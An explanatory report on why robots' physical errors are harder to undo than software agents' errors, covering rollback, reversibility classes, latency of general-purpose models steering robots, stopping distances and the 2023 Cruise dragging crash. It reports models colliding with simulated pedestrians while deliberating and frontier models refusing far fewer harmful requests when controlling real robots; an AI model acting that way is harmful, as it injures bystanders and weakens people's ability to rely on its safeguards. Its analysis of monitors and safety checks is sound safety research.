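# Why errors in the physical world are harder to undo than the errors of software agents

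## What undoing an error means, and which parts of it physical action removes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions and observing their results. Software agents edit files, query databases and fill in web forms. Robots increasingly run on related models, but their actions move physical objects, often with people nearby. Engineers who let a software agent act alone usually count on being able to undo its errors. Whether they can give robots the same freedom depends on how much they can undo when the action is physical.

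Suppose an agent told to tidy a project folder deletes a file the project still needs. If the folder is under version control (software that keeps every earlier version of each file), the user can restore the file byte for byte. Restoring it does not recover the time and computation used, or reverse whatever a colleague did in the meantime on the assumption that the file no longer existed. Without version control or a backup, the contents may be lost permanently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theory of how agents cope with changed instructions, therefore lists file deletion both as the exact inverse of creating a file and as an irreversible action when the data are unique and no backup exists.

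Suppose a robot carrying a glass of water to a table loses its grip, and the glass breaks on the floor. Some of the earlier state can also be restored here. The arm can return to its earlier pose, an engineer can reload the control program, and the logs still hold the camera images from before the fall, but none of this repairs the glass. The owner can sweep up the pieces and buy another glass, which for most purposes puts the household back where it was, apart from the money spent. That isn't true if the glass was an heirloom or somebody stepped on a shard. If the glass had landed on a rug and survived, the robot could have picked it up and carried on.

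*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, gives a laboratory example of the same point. If a cap slips while a robot is handling a vial, the cap may have moved and the threads may be partly disengaged. Returning the arm to its previous pose would not reverse either change.

### Rollback, compensation, staging, sandbox, retry

A *rollback* restores a system to an exact earlier state, saved as a *snapshot*. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that manages the state of software agents by saving and restoring local files and remote data as a unit. If an agent has created a file and updated a database since the last snapshot, the rollback has to undo both but keep the software that the agent installed earlier. The agent's working text stays unchanged, so the agent still knows which attempt failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores that text as well and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

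*Compensation* is a later action that repairs or makes up for an effect without erasing it. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. The idea comes from 1980s database research on long transactions, which a system often cannot reverse as a whole and instead offsets step by step. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) express the difference between digital rollback and physical compensation as an inequality. They argue that after a real collision, one can only take further actions to repair or respond to the damage.

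A *staging environment* is a copy of the working system on which people try a change before it goes live. A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which an agent's actions have no outside effects. One machine can serve as both. The more closely it resembles the working system, the more useful it is for staging, but its usefulness as a sandbox depends on how well it contains the effects of the agent's actions.

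A *retry* runs a failed step again. It works best when the failed attempt changed nothing, or when somebody has reversed its changes.

### Reversible actions and irrecoverable states

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions towards a goal, have a formal version of undoing. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that performing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing:

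*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = identity

*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) shows that if a planning problem has a solution and every action in it has an inverse, the problem contains no deadlocks, meaning states from which the goal is out of reach. An agent can therefore make any number of mistakes and still reach the goal. Later work loosened the requirement of a single inverse action. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) counts an action as reversible if some sequence of other actions, a "reverse plan", undoes its effects.

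Real actions often have more than one possible outcome, and undoing them costs something. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) call an action *weakly* reversible if at least one path leads back to the original state from each possible outcome, and *strongly* reversible if the agent has a policy that is sure to get back eventually. In their example, a shopping agent can always undo putting an item in a cart, at a cost of 1. If the agent places the order and the item ships, it must return the item (cost 10), search for it again (1) and put it back in the cart (1), so undoing the order costs at least 12. There is no upper limit, because the item may go out of stock each time the agent tries to add it, and the loop starts over. A designer who knows only that the order can be undone therefore doesn't know how much undoing it could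 cost. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable upper limit on the cost of return.

Their definition gives an odd result for the robot and the glass. Lifting a glass has at least three outcomes: the robot holds it, drops it intact, or breaks it. Reversibility requires a way back from every outcome, so the possibility of breakage makes the lift irreversible even in the weak sense. The framework also contains no probabilities, so a robot that breaks one glass in a million lifts is classified the same way as one that breaks every second glass. By this definition, almost any handling of a fragile object is irreversible. This is true, but it is little help in deciding whether to allow the handling, because that decision also depends on how likely and how serious the bad outcome is, which reversibility doesn't measure.

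An *irrecoverable state* is one from which the agent can no longer complete the task, whatever it does next. *HarnessPAI* (2026) shows a robot arm that may knock over a pot and so end the attempt. Irreversible actions do not always lead to such a state. A robot that breaks a glass while fetching water can still bring the water if there is another glass in the cupboard.

Recovery also depends heavily on who attempts it. *RoboRSI* (2026) reports that a released item landed outside its container during the development of a self-improving robot system. The operator ruled that a confirmed misplacement contaminates the scene, that a person has to reset it, and that the robot must not treat the item as a new object to pick up. This left the robot with no permitted way to continue, though the person standing next to it could reset the scene.

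### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a vocabulary of five classes for sorting an agent's actions before it takes them. Each class has a suggested rule for how freely the agent may act. The "principal" in the table is the actor whose existing authority and means of recovery are in question.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
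|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside changes, so nothing needs recovering | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal can write the recorded earlier state back, and nobody outside has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on an agreed budget |
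| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it; includes disclosing information | Never act alone |

Three conditions for exact restoration separate R1 from the levels below it. The system must have recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The principal must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deleted file in a private folder under version control meets all three conditions. A message sent to a customer fails the last. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because deletion does not make the customer forget what they have read.

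Restoring an earlier state requires a record of that state and the ability to recreate it. A broken glass meets neither requirement. A photograph may show where the glass stood, but that is far less than its full state, and even a perfect record would be useless because no one can return the glass to that state. In software, whoever has the authority to change a state usually also has the means, so the ability to restore it can seem like a matter of permissions. The owner of a broken glass has full authority to restore it but no way to do so.

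Two features of the scheme limit its use for robots. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes of physical state in R3, so a robot that moves a cup from the table to the shelf would have to ask each time, even though it can move the cup straight back. Their classes also describe only actions that succeed as requested, which leaves out malfunctions such as dropping a glass. For a robot, the labels therefore make sense only when applied to outcomes. An ordinary broken glass is in R2 because someone can buy another, a broken heirloom is in R4, and the command "carry the glass" fits no single class. Waghmare and Sufi tried the scheme out on files, databases and browser tabs. It is best to treat it as a shared vocabulary, since whether it fits robots is still an open question.

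### The argument in five premises

The claim that physical errors are harder to undo combines several claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The table lists five. Its right-hand columns draw on *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper by the group Grid Robotics that compares typical coding agents with physical agents on eleven aspects of their work.

| Premise | Typical coding agent | Physical agent |
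|---|---|---|
| There is no snapshot of the world | Version control and snapshots bring back earlier states | No rollback of physical state after a collision or damage |
| There is no faithful copy to try things on | Sandboxes that developers copy, reset and run in parallel | Simulators that are faithful for rigid bodies in motion but not for all physics of contact |
| Retries start from a changed scene | Repeatable attempts, with fast automated tests | Resets that take time and often a person; slow and costly checks |
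| Errors can hurt bodies | No body to manage | A body that heats up, wears, drifts and breaks |
| The world does not pause | Can wait, pause or run faster | Low-level control must keep up with real time |

The comparison is a considered judgement, not a measurement, and its middle column describes the most favourable case in software, an agent writing code in a sandbox. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* acknowledges that web agents and computer-use agents, which operate sites and desktop programs much as a person would, also face environments that change, hide part of their state or allow no rollback. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what changes between computer use and robot use, makes the same point and names external services, permissions and irreversible transactions as the causes. Rollback is also less common in software than people tend to assume.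 *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

How hard an error is to undo therefore depends mainly on whether the action stays inside a closed, recorded environment. Robots nearly always act outside such an environment, and software agents sometimes do. How much harder robots' errors are to undo is an empirical question, and each premise of the argument has to be checked separately.

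Zhai and colleagues split an agent's situation into what the agent believes and what it has done to the world. Beliefs can always be rolled back because they are data, but the world can be only partly restored. Engineers can therefore restore a robot's memory perfectly and find that it no longer matches the room. Chen and colleagues add that a failed physical action can move objects, change their material condition and use up the robot's supplies without leaving a complete record. Before a robot can plan a recovery, it has to find out what state it is in. The premise that the physical world has no snapshot to restore looks secure in general, but it is weaker for tidy settings, where only a few positions matter and the robot can put things back well enough.

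**No faithful copy.** Simulations copy the physical world with varying accuracy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* itself cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes, by training thousands of simulated copies in parallel. *RESET* (2026), a study of robots that practise in a simulated reconstruction of a real scene, tested one defect at a time: objects up to 20 percent too large or too small, a table 2 centimetres too low, friction at 0.3 times its correct value, and mass at three times. Practice still worked with most of these defects, but suffered when the faulty simulation hid a failure that the correct scene would have shown. The success rates measured in faulty simulations were nevertheless unreliable. A flawed copy can therefore be good enough for training but not for certification, which is the purpose of a staging environment in software.

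**Retries from a changed scene.** In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much retries help a robot. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p* and the robot always recognises a failure, the chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.85, allowing up to five attempts per step raises the success rate of a ten-step task from about 20 percent to about 99.9 percent. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative, because a good system diagnoses the failure and adjusts its next attempt.

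Retrying can fix a missed grasp, which leaves the object where it was, but not a broken object. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *q* of failed attempts ends in an irrecoverable state, the chance of completing a step cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*), however many attempts the robot has. If one failure in ten is irrecoverable, the ten-step task succeeds about 84 percent of the time, and extra attempts add almost nothing. Retrying keeps most of its value, but almost all the remaining failures are ones that no retry can fix.

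Retrying can also cause further harm. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that a command that seems to have timed out may have finished, so repeating it would perform the physical action twice. Software agents have the same problem when their actions have effects outside the machine. *Always-On Agents* describes agents that, after a restore, compose a slightly different request and send a payment again.

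In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist Vijay Kumar contrasts the "digital sandbox" of language and images with actions that carry "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects". His co-author George Pappas gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not over someone's hand. The instruction to pour can be harmless in itself but dangerous because of what else is in the room, so a filter that checks only instructions will miss the danger. Robots also damage themselves, though often mildly. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), one robot swung its base into a cabinet and later overloaded a wrist while lifting a bucket, and another knocked a camera with its elbow. The model controlling the robots turned each mishap into a rule for its later programs, and it recalibrated the camera itself. Physical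 contact evidently makes an error grave only where people are within reach or the forces are large.

Physical action can remove the ability to pause without consequences. A coding agent can stop halfway through a task, and its folder will be the same an hour later if nobody else is using it. A robot that stops halfway across a kitchen with a full tray still has to hold the tray, and people still walk towards it. Stopping therefore has effects of its own, and if the robot deliberates for a minute, the scene may change before it acts. Software agents that trade shares or manage a live server are under the same pressure.

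### Reversing an effect, its severity, and reversing a deployment

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish whether an effect can be reversed from how bad it is, which discussions of agent safety often conflate. They do not offer reversibility as a substitute for judging severity. A scratch on a table is permanent but trivial. If an agent locks a hospital's staff out of their records for an hour, an administrator can fully reverse the lockout, but patients may have been harmed in the meantime. A rule based on reversibility alone would stop the robot that might scratch the table and let the agent access the records. Of the five premises, the one about bodies mainly concerns how severe errors are, while those about snapshots, copies and retries concern whether anyone can prevent or reverse them.

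A manufacturer can also reverse a deployment. If its robots have dropped more glasses since Tuesday's software version, it can put Monday's version back on all of them with an over-the-air update, which sends software through a network connection. This is a rollback in the strict sense, exact and often fast, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends it for robots that revise their own tools and rules. However, it restores only the program. As an example from chemistry, *Physical AI* notes that restoring an earlier software version does not unmix the wrong reagent.

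A reversible deployment lets a manufacturer limit how many times an error is repeated. If 1,000 robots each carry 20 glasses a day, and a new version drops and breaks one glass in 500, 40 glasses break each day. A manufacturer that withdraws the version after three days has 120 to replace. It could reasonably accept that risk and release the version early, because each glass costs little and withdrawing the version limits how many break. If the errors were injuries, a quick withdrawal would still prevent later ones, but the manufacturer would need evidence gathered beforehand to justify the release.

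## General-purpose models controlling robots while the world keeps moving

OpenAI released the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within weeks, people had used it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slice cucumbers and drive a car in a parking lot, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and it can control robots without further training for each task. But it takes seconds, sometimes tens of seconds, to choose a movement. Tests of Astra therefore give a first measure of how much worse a robot performs because the world keeps moving while the model chooses.

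### From the slow model to the motors

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides a robot's control software into three layers. A reasoning model such as Astra interprets the request, chooses the next step and judges from camera images whether the last step worked. It passes each step to a skill, such as a path planner or a vision-language-action model, which is a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The skill sends targets to a real-time controller, which drives the motors and keeps the body balanced. The controller updates every 1 to 20 milliseconds and the skills that control movement update roughly 5 to 200 times a second, while a frontier model can take tens of seconds to make one decision. All three layers run at once, so an arm can follow its path while the model chooses the next step. The model can also send targets straight to the controller,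 or write a program that replaces a skill.

With this division of labour, even stopping takes several steps. Suppose a user says "not the red cup, the blue one" while the arm is reaching for the red cup. The model sends a command to cancel the grasp, and the command returns without an error, but that may mean only that the skill's software has received the request. The controller may still be finishing a movement, and the arm keeps its momentum until the motors have absorbed it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore distinguishes three stages of cancellation: requested by the model, accepted by the skill, and complete. The *harness* (the software that connects the model to sensors and skills) has to confirm that the motion has ended and that the body is in a stable pose before it sends a conflicting command.

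### What the early evaluations found

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra on six kinds of simulated robot task. In some runs Astra worked alone, and in others it reviewed and corrected movements proposed by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 456 hard tasks with simulated robots of many types. Tests on real robots are fewer and smaller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes one that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot.

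| Evaluation | Robot and task | Astra's success | World while the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbot Team | Simulated single arm: picking, placing, stacking; 50 trials | 98% alone, 92% with π0.5 | Paused |
| Galbot Team | Simulated two-armed robot: sorting, packing, folding; 50 trials | 26% alone, 48% with π0.5 | Paused |
| Galbot Team | Simulated mobile robot: household tasks; 75 trials | 33% alone, 39% with π0.5 | Paused |
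| Galbot Team | Simulated humanoid: one obstacle course; 5 attempts | None reached the goal | Paused |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated robots of many types; 456 tasks, one attempt each | 34% | Paused |
| Toropov | Real two-armed robot: selecting the right object | 90% on the harder test | Live |

Astra does well on tasks that consist of recognising objects and putting them somewhere. On the single-arm tasks in the first row, π0.5 alone scored only 36 percent. Astra does poorly when success depends on fine contact. When the Galbot Team had it turn a cylinder in a robot hand, the cylinder was close enough to its target angle in 0.5 percent of time steps, against 77 percent for a controller trained for that one task. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that on simpler tasks Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted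 a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20.

The test conditions matter about as much as the model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists success rates between 22 and 85 percent for Astra on the same simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. Astra scored lowest when it had a short recipe for each task and sent its targets straight to the controller, and highest when it had a set of general tools and about a page of guidance per task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave Astra examples to imitate and up to ten times the usual number of steps. Extra steps can account for almost all of a system's successes. One system's success rate fell from 47 percent to 1 percent when evaluators counted only what it had achieved within RoboDojo's own limit. A robot with unlimited small steps can correct most of its errors in a scene that holds still, so such scores are weak evidence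 of whether it would correct them in time if the scene were moving.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much rollback would help a robot if it were possible. On 391 tasks, Astra succeeded in 28 percent when it had only the robot's sensors and usually no way to reset the scene. Telling it the exact state of every object raised this to 45 percent. Letting it return to saved states as often as it liked instead raised it to 53 percent, and doing both raised it to 68 percent. About two thirds of the successes with resets alone came in episodes that began from a saved state, which let Astra retry a hard stage without repeating the earlier ones. The ability to undo errors therefore helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene, and real robots have neither.

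Pausing also hides how long the model takes. In the Galbot Team's last attempt at the obstacle course, 30 seconds of walking required 250 calls to Astra averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.75 hours of computation. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test on a real arm in which coding agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person completes in 20 seconds.

### Paused and live tests

A paused test freezes the scene from the moment the model receives its camera image until the robot starts to act, so it measures whether the model picks a good action for the scene in the image. A live test also measures whether that action is still good when it begins, and what happens to the robot in the meantime. The two tests should agree if nothing moves, as with a block on a table, so a slow model can do well on a real arm if nobody touches the table. Toropov had to make adjustments for latency,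 but Astra still beat a conventional control program by 90 percent to 30 percent on the harder test. However, the robot's own body is also part of the scene. Huxiu reports that when Astra took direct control of a walking four-legged robot, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up.

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Astra, each steer a simulated delivery robot along the same 36 routes through crowded city streets in both paused and live modes. At every step, the model received camera images and chose one of 16 actions, each a move of 1, 2 or 4 metres, a turn or a short wait. In paused mode, the pedestrians and vehicles froze while the model computed and moved again while the robot acted. In live mode, they moved continuously.

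| Average over eight models | Paused | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Trips that reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip while the robot acted | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Collisions per trip while the model computed | 0 | 34.3 |
| Trips ended by hitting a vehicle, out of 288 | 25 | 17 |

Astra reached the destination on every live trip, but never safely. Its collisions rose from 2.5 per trip in paused mode to 29.8 in live mode. The paused test also did not show which model would be safest live. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in paused mode, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did in live mode.

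The twelvefold rise in collisions overstates the danger. The simulator can count one long contact several times. Most contacts happened while the robot was waiting for its next command, and on a real pavement many people would walk around it. Collisions with vehicles, the most serious kind, became slightly rarer. The robot also had no fast control layer to brake or step aside without waiting for the model, which a well-designed real robot would have. The near doubling of collisions while the robot was acting is the hardest result to dismiss. It occurred even though the models chose shorter moves in live mode, where their instructions advised caution, and it is consistent with the models acting on outdated images. But delay was not the only problem, because four out of five paused trips also included a safety event.

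When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions rose on average from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. The models made slightly fewer errors while moving, but they left the robot standing among pedestrians for longer. Astra's response time rose from 7.7 to 14.6 seconds, and its collisions rose from 29.8 to 51.8 per trip. Reducing the reasoning effort does not reliably prevent collisions either. At low effort, Fable 5.1 answered in 2.8 seconds instead of 5.8, but it needed twice as many decisions to cover a route and collided more often.

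Wang and colleagues found a milder effect on 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, such as catching a ball. Astra solved 23 paused and 17 live, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4. All three did worse live, though the exact gaps are uncertain because each model attempted each test only once. The models also changed their approach. In 61 percent of the paused attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled, the model chose one short movement at a time and looked again before the next. In 97 percent of the live attempts, it wrote a program to control the robot, and the program could usually react without waiting for the model. The models in *RT-Safe* could not write such programs, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

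A high score in a paused simulator is therefore some reason to let a robot sort objects on a table by itself, but not to let it carry them down a busy corridor. The corridor task requires a live test of the whole robot, including any fast controllers it has. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that evaluators report paused and live results separately and state the age of each observation, which is the time between when an image is captured and when the resulting action takes effect.

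### How far a robot travels before it stops

The cost of delay is easy to calculate for a moving robot. Suppose the robot travels at speed *v* when somebody steps into its path, and that it begins to brake *t* seconds later. During the delay it covers a distance of *vt*. If it then slows down at a constant rate *a*, it comes to rest after *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

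*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and braking at 2 metres per second squared travels 0.56 metres while braking. A delay of half a second before braking adds 0.75 metres, bringing the stopping distance to about 1.3 metres. A delay of two seconds adds 3 metres, bringing it to about 3.6. The table also includes a delay of 0.1 seconds, typical of a fast detector, and the 7.7 seconds that Astra took per decision in *RT-Safe*. Its last column uses the same formula to give the highest speed from which the robot can stop within one metre.

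| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 1.5 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.7 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.3 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 s | 3.6 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 7.7 s | 12.1 m | 0.13 m/s |

The delay starts when the hazard appears, so it includes the wait for the next camera image, network transmission and any queue of earlier commands, as well as the model's computing time. If the model receives only one image per decision, a person who steps out just after an image is taken will not appear until the next one, so the delay can approach two full decision times.

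The formula also gives the last moment at which a correction still helps. If an obstacle stands *D* metres ahead, the robot will hit it in *D*/*v* seconds. To stop short of it, the system has to notice the obstacle within

*D*/*v* − *t* − *v*/(2*a*)

seconds. With the obstacle 3 metres away and a delay of half a second, this leaves about 1.1 seconds. A correction up to 0.4 seconds later would still soften the impact, and after that it would achieve nothing. With a delay of two seconds, the result is negative. The last useful moment has already passed, and the brakes come on just as the robot hits the obstacle at full speed. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the deadline comes earlier still. A deleted file under version control has no comparable deadline, since its owner can restore it tomorrow as well as today.

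### Four ways to reduce the danger

**Fast local controllers** handle events that happen too quickly for the model to respond. A glass that slips from a hand 90 centimetres above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds. People catch such slips by reflex, tightening their grip 74 milliseconds after the slip starts, according to a measurement cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. A local controller can similarly tighten a robot's grip, keep the robot on its feet or steer it around an obstacle that it detects. It also keeps working when the network connection fails, which is one reason the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen expects robots to need a small model on board, Understanding Robots reports.

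However, a controller of this kind cannot detect that the task has changed, and may carry out an outdated instruction precisely. Training can improve a fast layer. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to steer their delivery robot with a fixed delay of three seconds. On streets it had not seen before, its collisions fell from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 metres, which is still far too many for a pavement.

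**Event monitors** watch for a few urgent events, such as a person entering the workspace, and trigger a protective response without querying the model. This reduces the largest term in the formula. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, replacing Astra's 7.7 seconds with a detector's 0.1 shortens the stop from 12 metres to 0.7. The remaining braking distance depends on speed, brakes and floor, which no monitor can change. A monitor also reacts only to events that its designers foresaw or its detector recognises. An automatic safety response can also cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her when it moved again to pull over. Developers also have little evidence of how well monitors work, because the benchmarks that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reviews do not measure the time from hazard to response on a real robot.

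A model's refusals cannot replace such outside checks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites another study in which six frontier models refused 72 percent of harmful requests made in text but only 18 percent when they were controlling a real robot.

**Planning the next movement during the current one** removes the pauses between movements. In real-time chunking, a method for vision-language-action models, the model computes the next short sequence of actions while the robot carries out the current one. This suits models such as π0.5, which has a reported median computing time of about 47 milliseconds. Astra took 18.56 seconds per call in one test of direct control, so the robot would need almost 19 seconds of movement planned in advance, or 28 metres at 1.5 metres per second. Overlap can still save a lot of time when little in the scene changes. In one system, letting the model reason while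 the robot moved cut the time for swapping two blocks from 34.7 to 12.5 minutes, although its developers do not attribute the whole saving to the overlap. Overlap does not help with surprises, because the model plans the next movement from an image taken before they happen. Some newer methods try to predict what the scene will look like when the movement starts, which works only as far as the scene is predictable.

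**Slower motion** needs no new technology. The distance covered during the delay falls in proportion to the speed, and the braking distance falls with the square of the speed. Any impact is also gentler, which is one reason for limits on speed and force near people. But as the delay grows, the robot has to move much more slowly. If Astra alone had to stop a robot within one metre, the figures in the last column of the table would limit the robot to 13 centimetres per second, about a tenth of walking pace. Moving in short stages also requires more decisions. In *RT-Safe*, the models halved their share of 4-metre moves in live mode and needed 60 decisions per trip instead of 46. Each extra decision left the robot standing in the crowd for another 19 seconds on average, and most of the collisions happened while it was standing there.

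## The Cruise robotaxi of October 2023: a safety stop that made the injury worse

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise and had nobody on board, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The taxi moved off because Cruise had designed its cars, as a safety measure, to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. The simulated delivery robots described above hit people while their models took seconds to choose a movement, but Cruise's car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to find out where the woman was.

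Most public knowledge of the crash comes from two documents that Cruise (2024) released together: an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an analysis of the car's logs by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines them into a single timeline. Cruise commissioned both documents and blacked out many passages of Exponent's. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light, which makes their findings against Cruise more credible than those in its favour.

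### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light, to the right of a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross the street on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

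| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
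| 0 s | The front bumper hits her, and the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off and drags her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a wheel on her legs | 0 |

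The stopping-distance formula from the previous section shows how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid her. When she landed, it was travelling at 8.23 metres per second and had 6.55 metres left. If braking had begun at full strength at that moment, the necessary deceleration would have been

*a* = *v*²/(2*d*) = 8.23²/(2 × 6.55) ≈ 5.2 m/s²

An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road, but brakes take a moment to respond. Allowing for this delay, Exponent calculated that the software would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed. The software requested it about half a second later. By then the car was some 2 metres from her and would have needed to decelerate at about 17 m/s², more than its tyres could deliver.

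Koopman concludes that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time, whereas Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable". The two statements are compatible. A car that reacted only once the pedestrian was in its lane would have had to react instantly to avoid her, though braking a little earlier than it did would have softened the impact.

The car had an earlier warning, because the Nissan hit her in plain view of its cameras. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres short of the place where it would run her over, and braking gently, at 1.3 m/s², would have been enough to avoid this. But its software only checked whether the Nissan or the woman would cross the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other, and it tracked her only intermittently after the collision.

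Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. By these figures, a quick driver would have had more room than Exponent's conclusion suggests, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. A driver who reacted to the first collision in 2 seconds would have covered about 16 metres before braking and 4 metres while braking, stopping 3 metres short of her, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her at full speed.

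### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position, which came from laser sensors called lidars. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, and they could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there if the software had recorded a frontal impact.

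The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this rule did not require it to move. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position as a valid place to stop. According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor.

Better recognition of people would not have prevented the pullover, because the software already treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent also found no sign of broken hardware or a software malfunction. The design allowed a car to drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian if the impact seemed to be at the side.

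Once the car was moving, several sensors registered signs of the woman. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. A front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's motion. The resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put the car in a *degraded state*, Cruise's term for when a malfunction limits what the car can do. The dragging ended because the car diagnosed this fault and stopped. Otherwise the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's investigation.

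No human could have intervened during the twentieth of a second between the stop and the second movement. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Their role was also narrow. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes remote assistance as information or advice that helps a vehicle continue its trip, and excludes steering or braking in real time. According to Luu, one operator recalled in Cruise's internal review that the woman was flung onto the hood, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over, but Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

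Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. That seems right, since connecting took only seconds. Firefighters and police arrived eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was, and it stayed there while rescuers freed the pedestrian.

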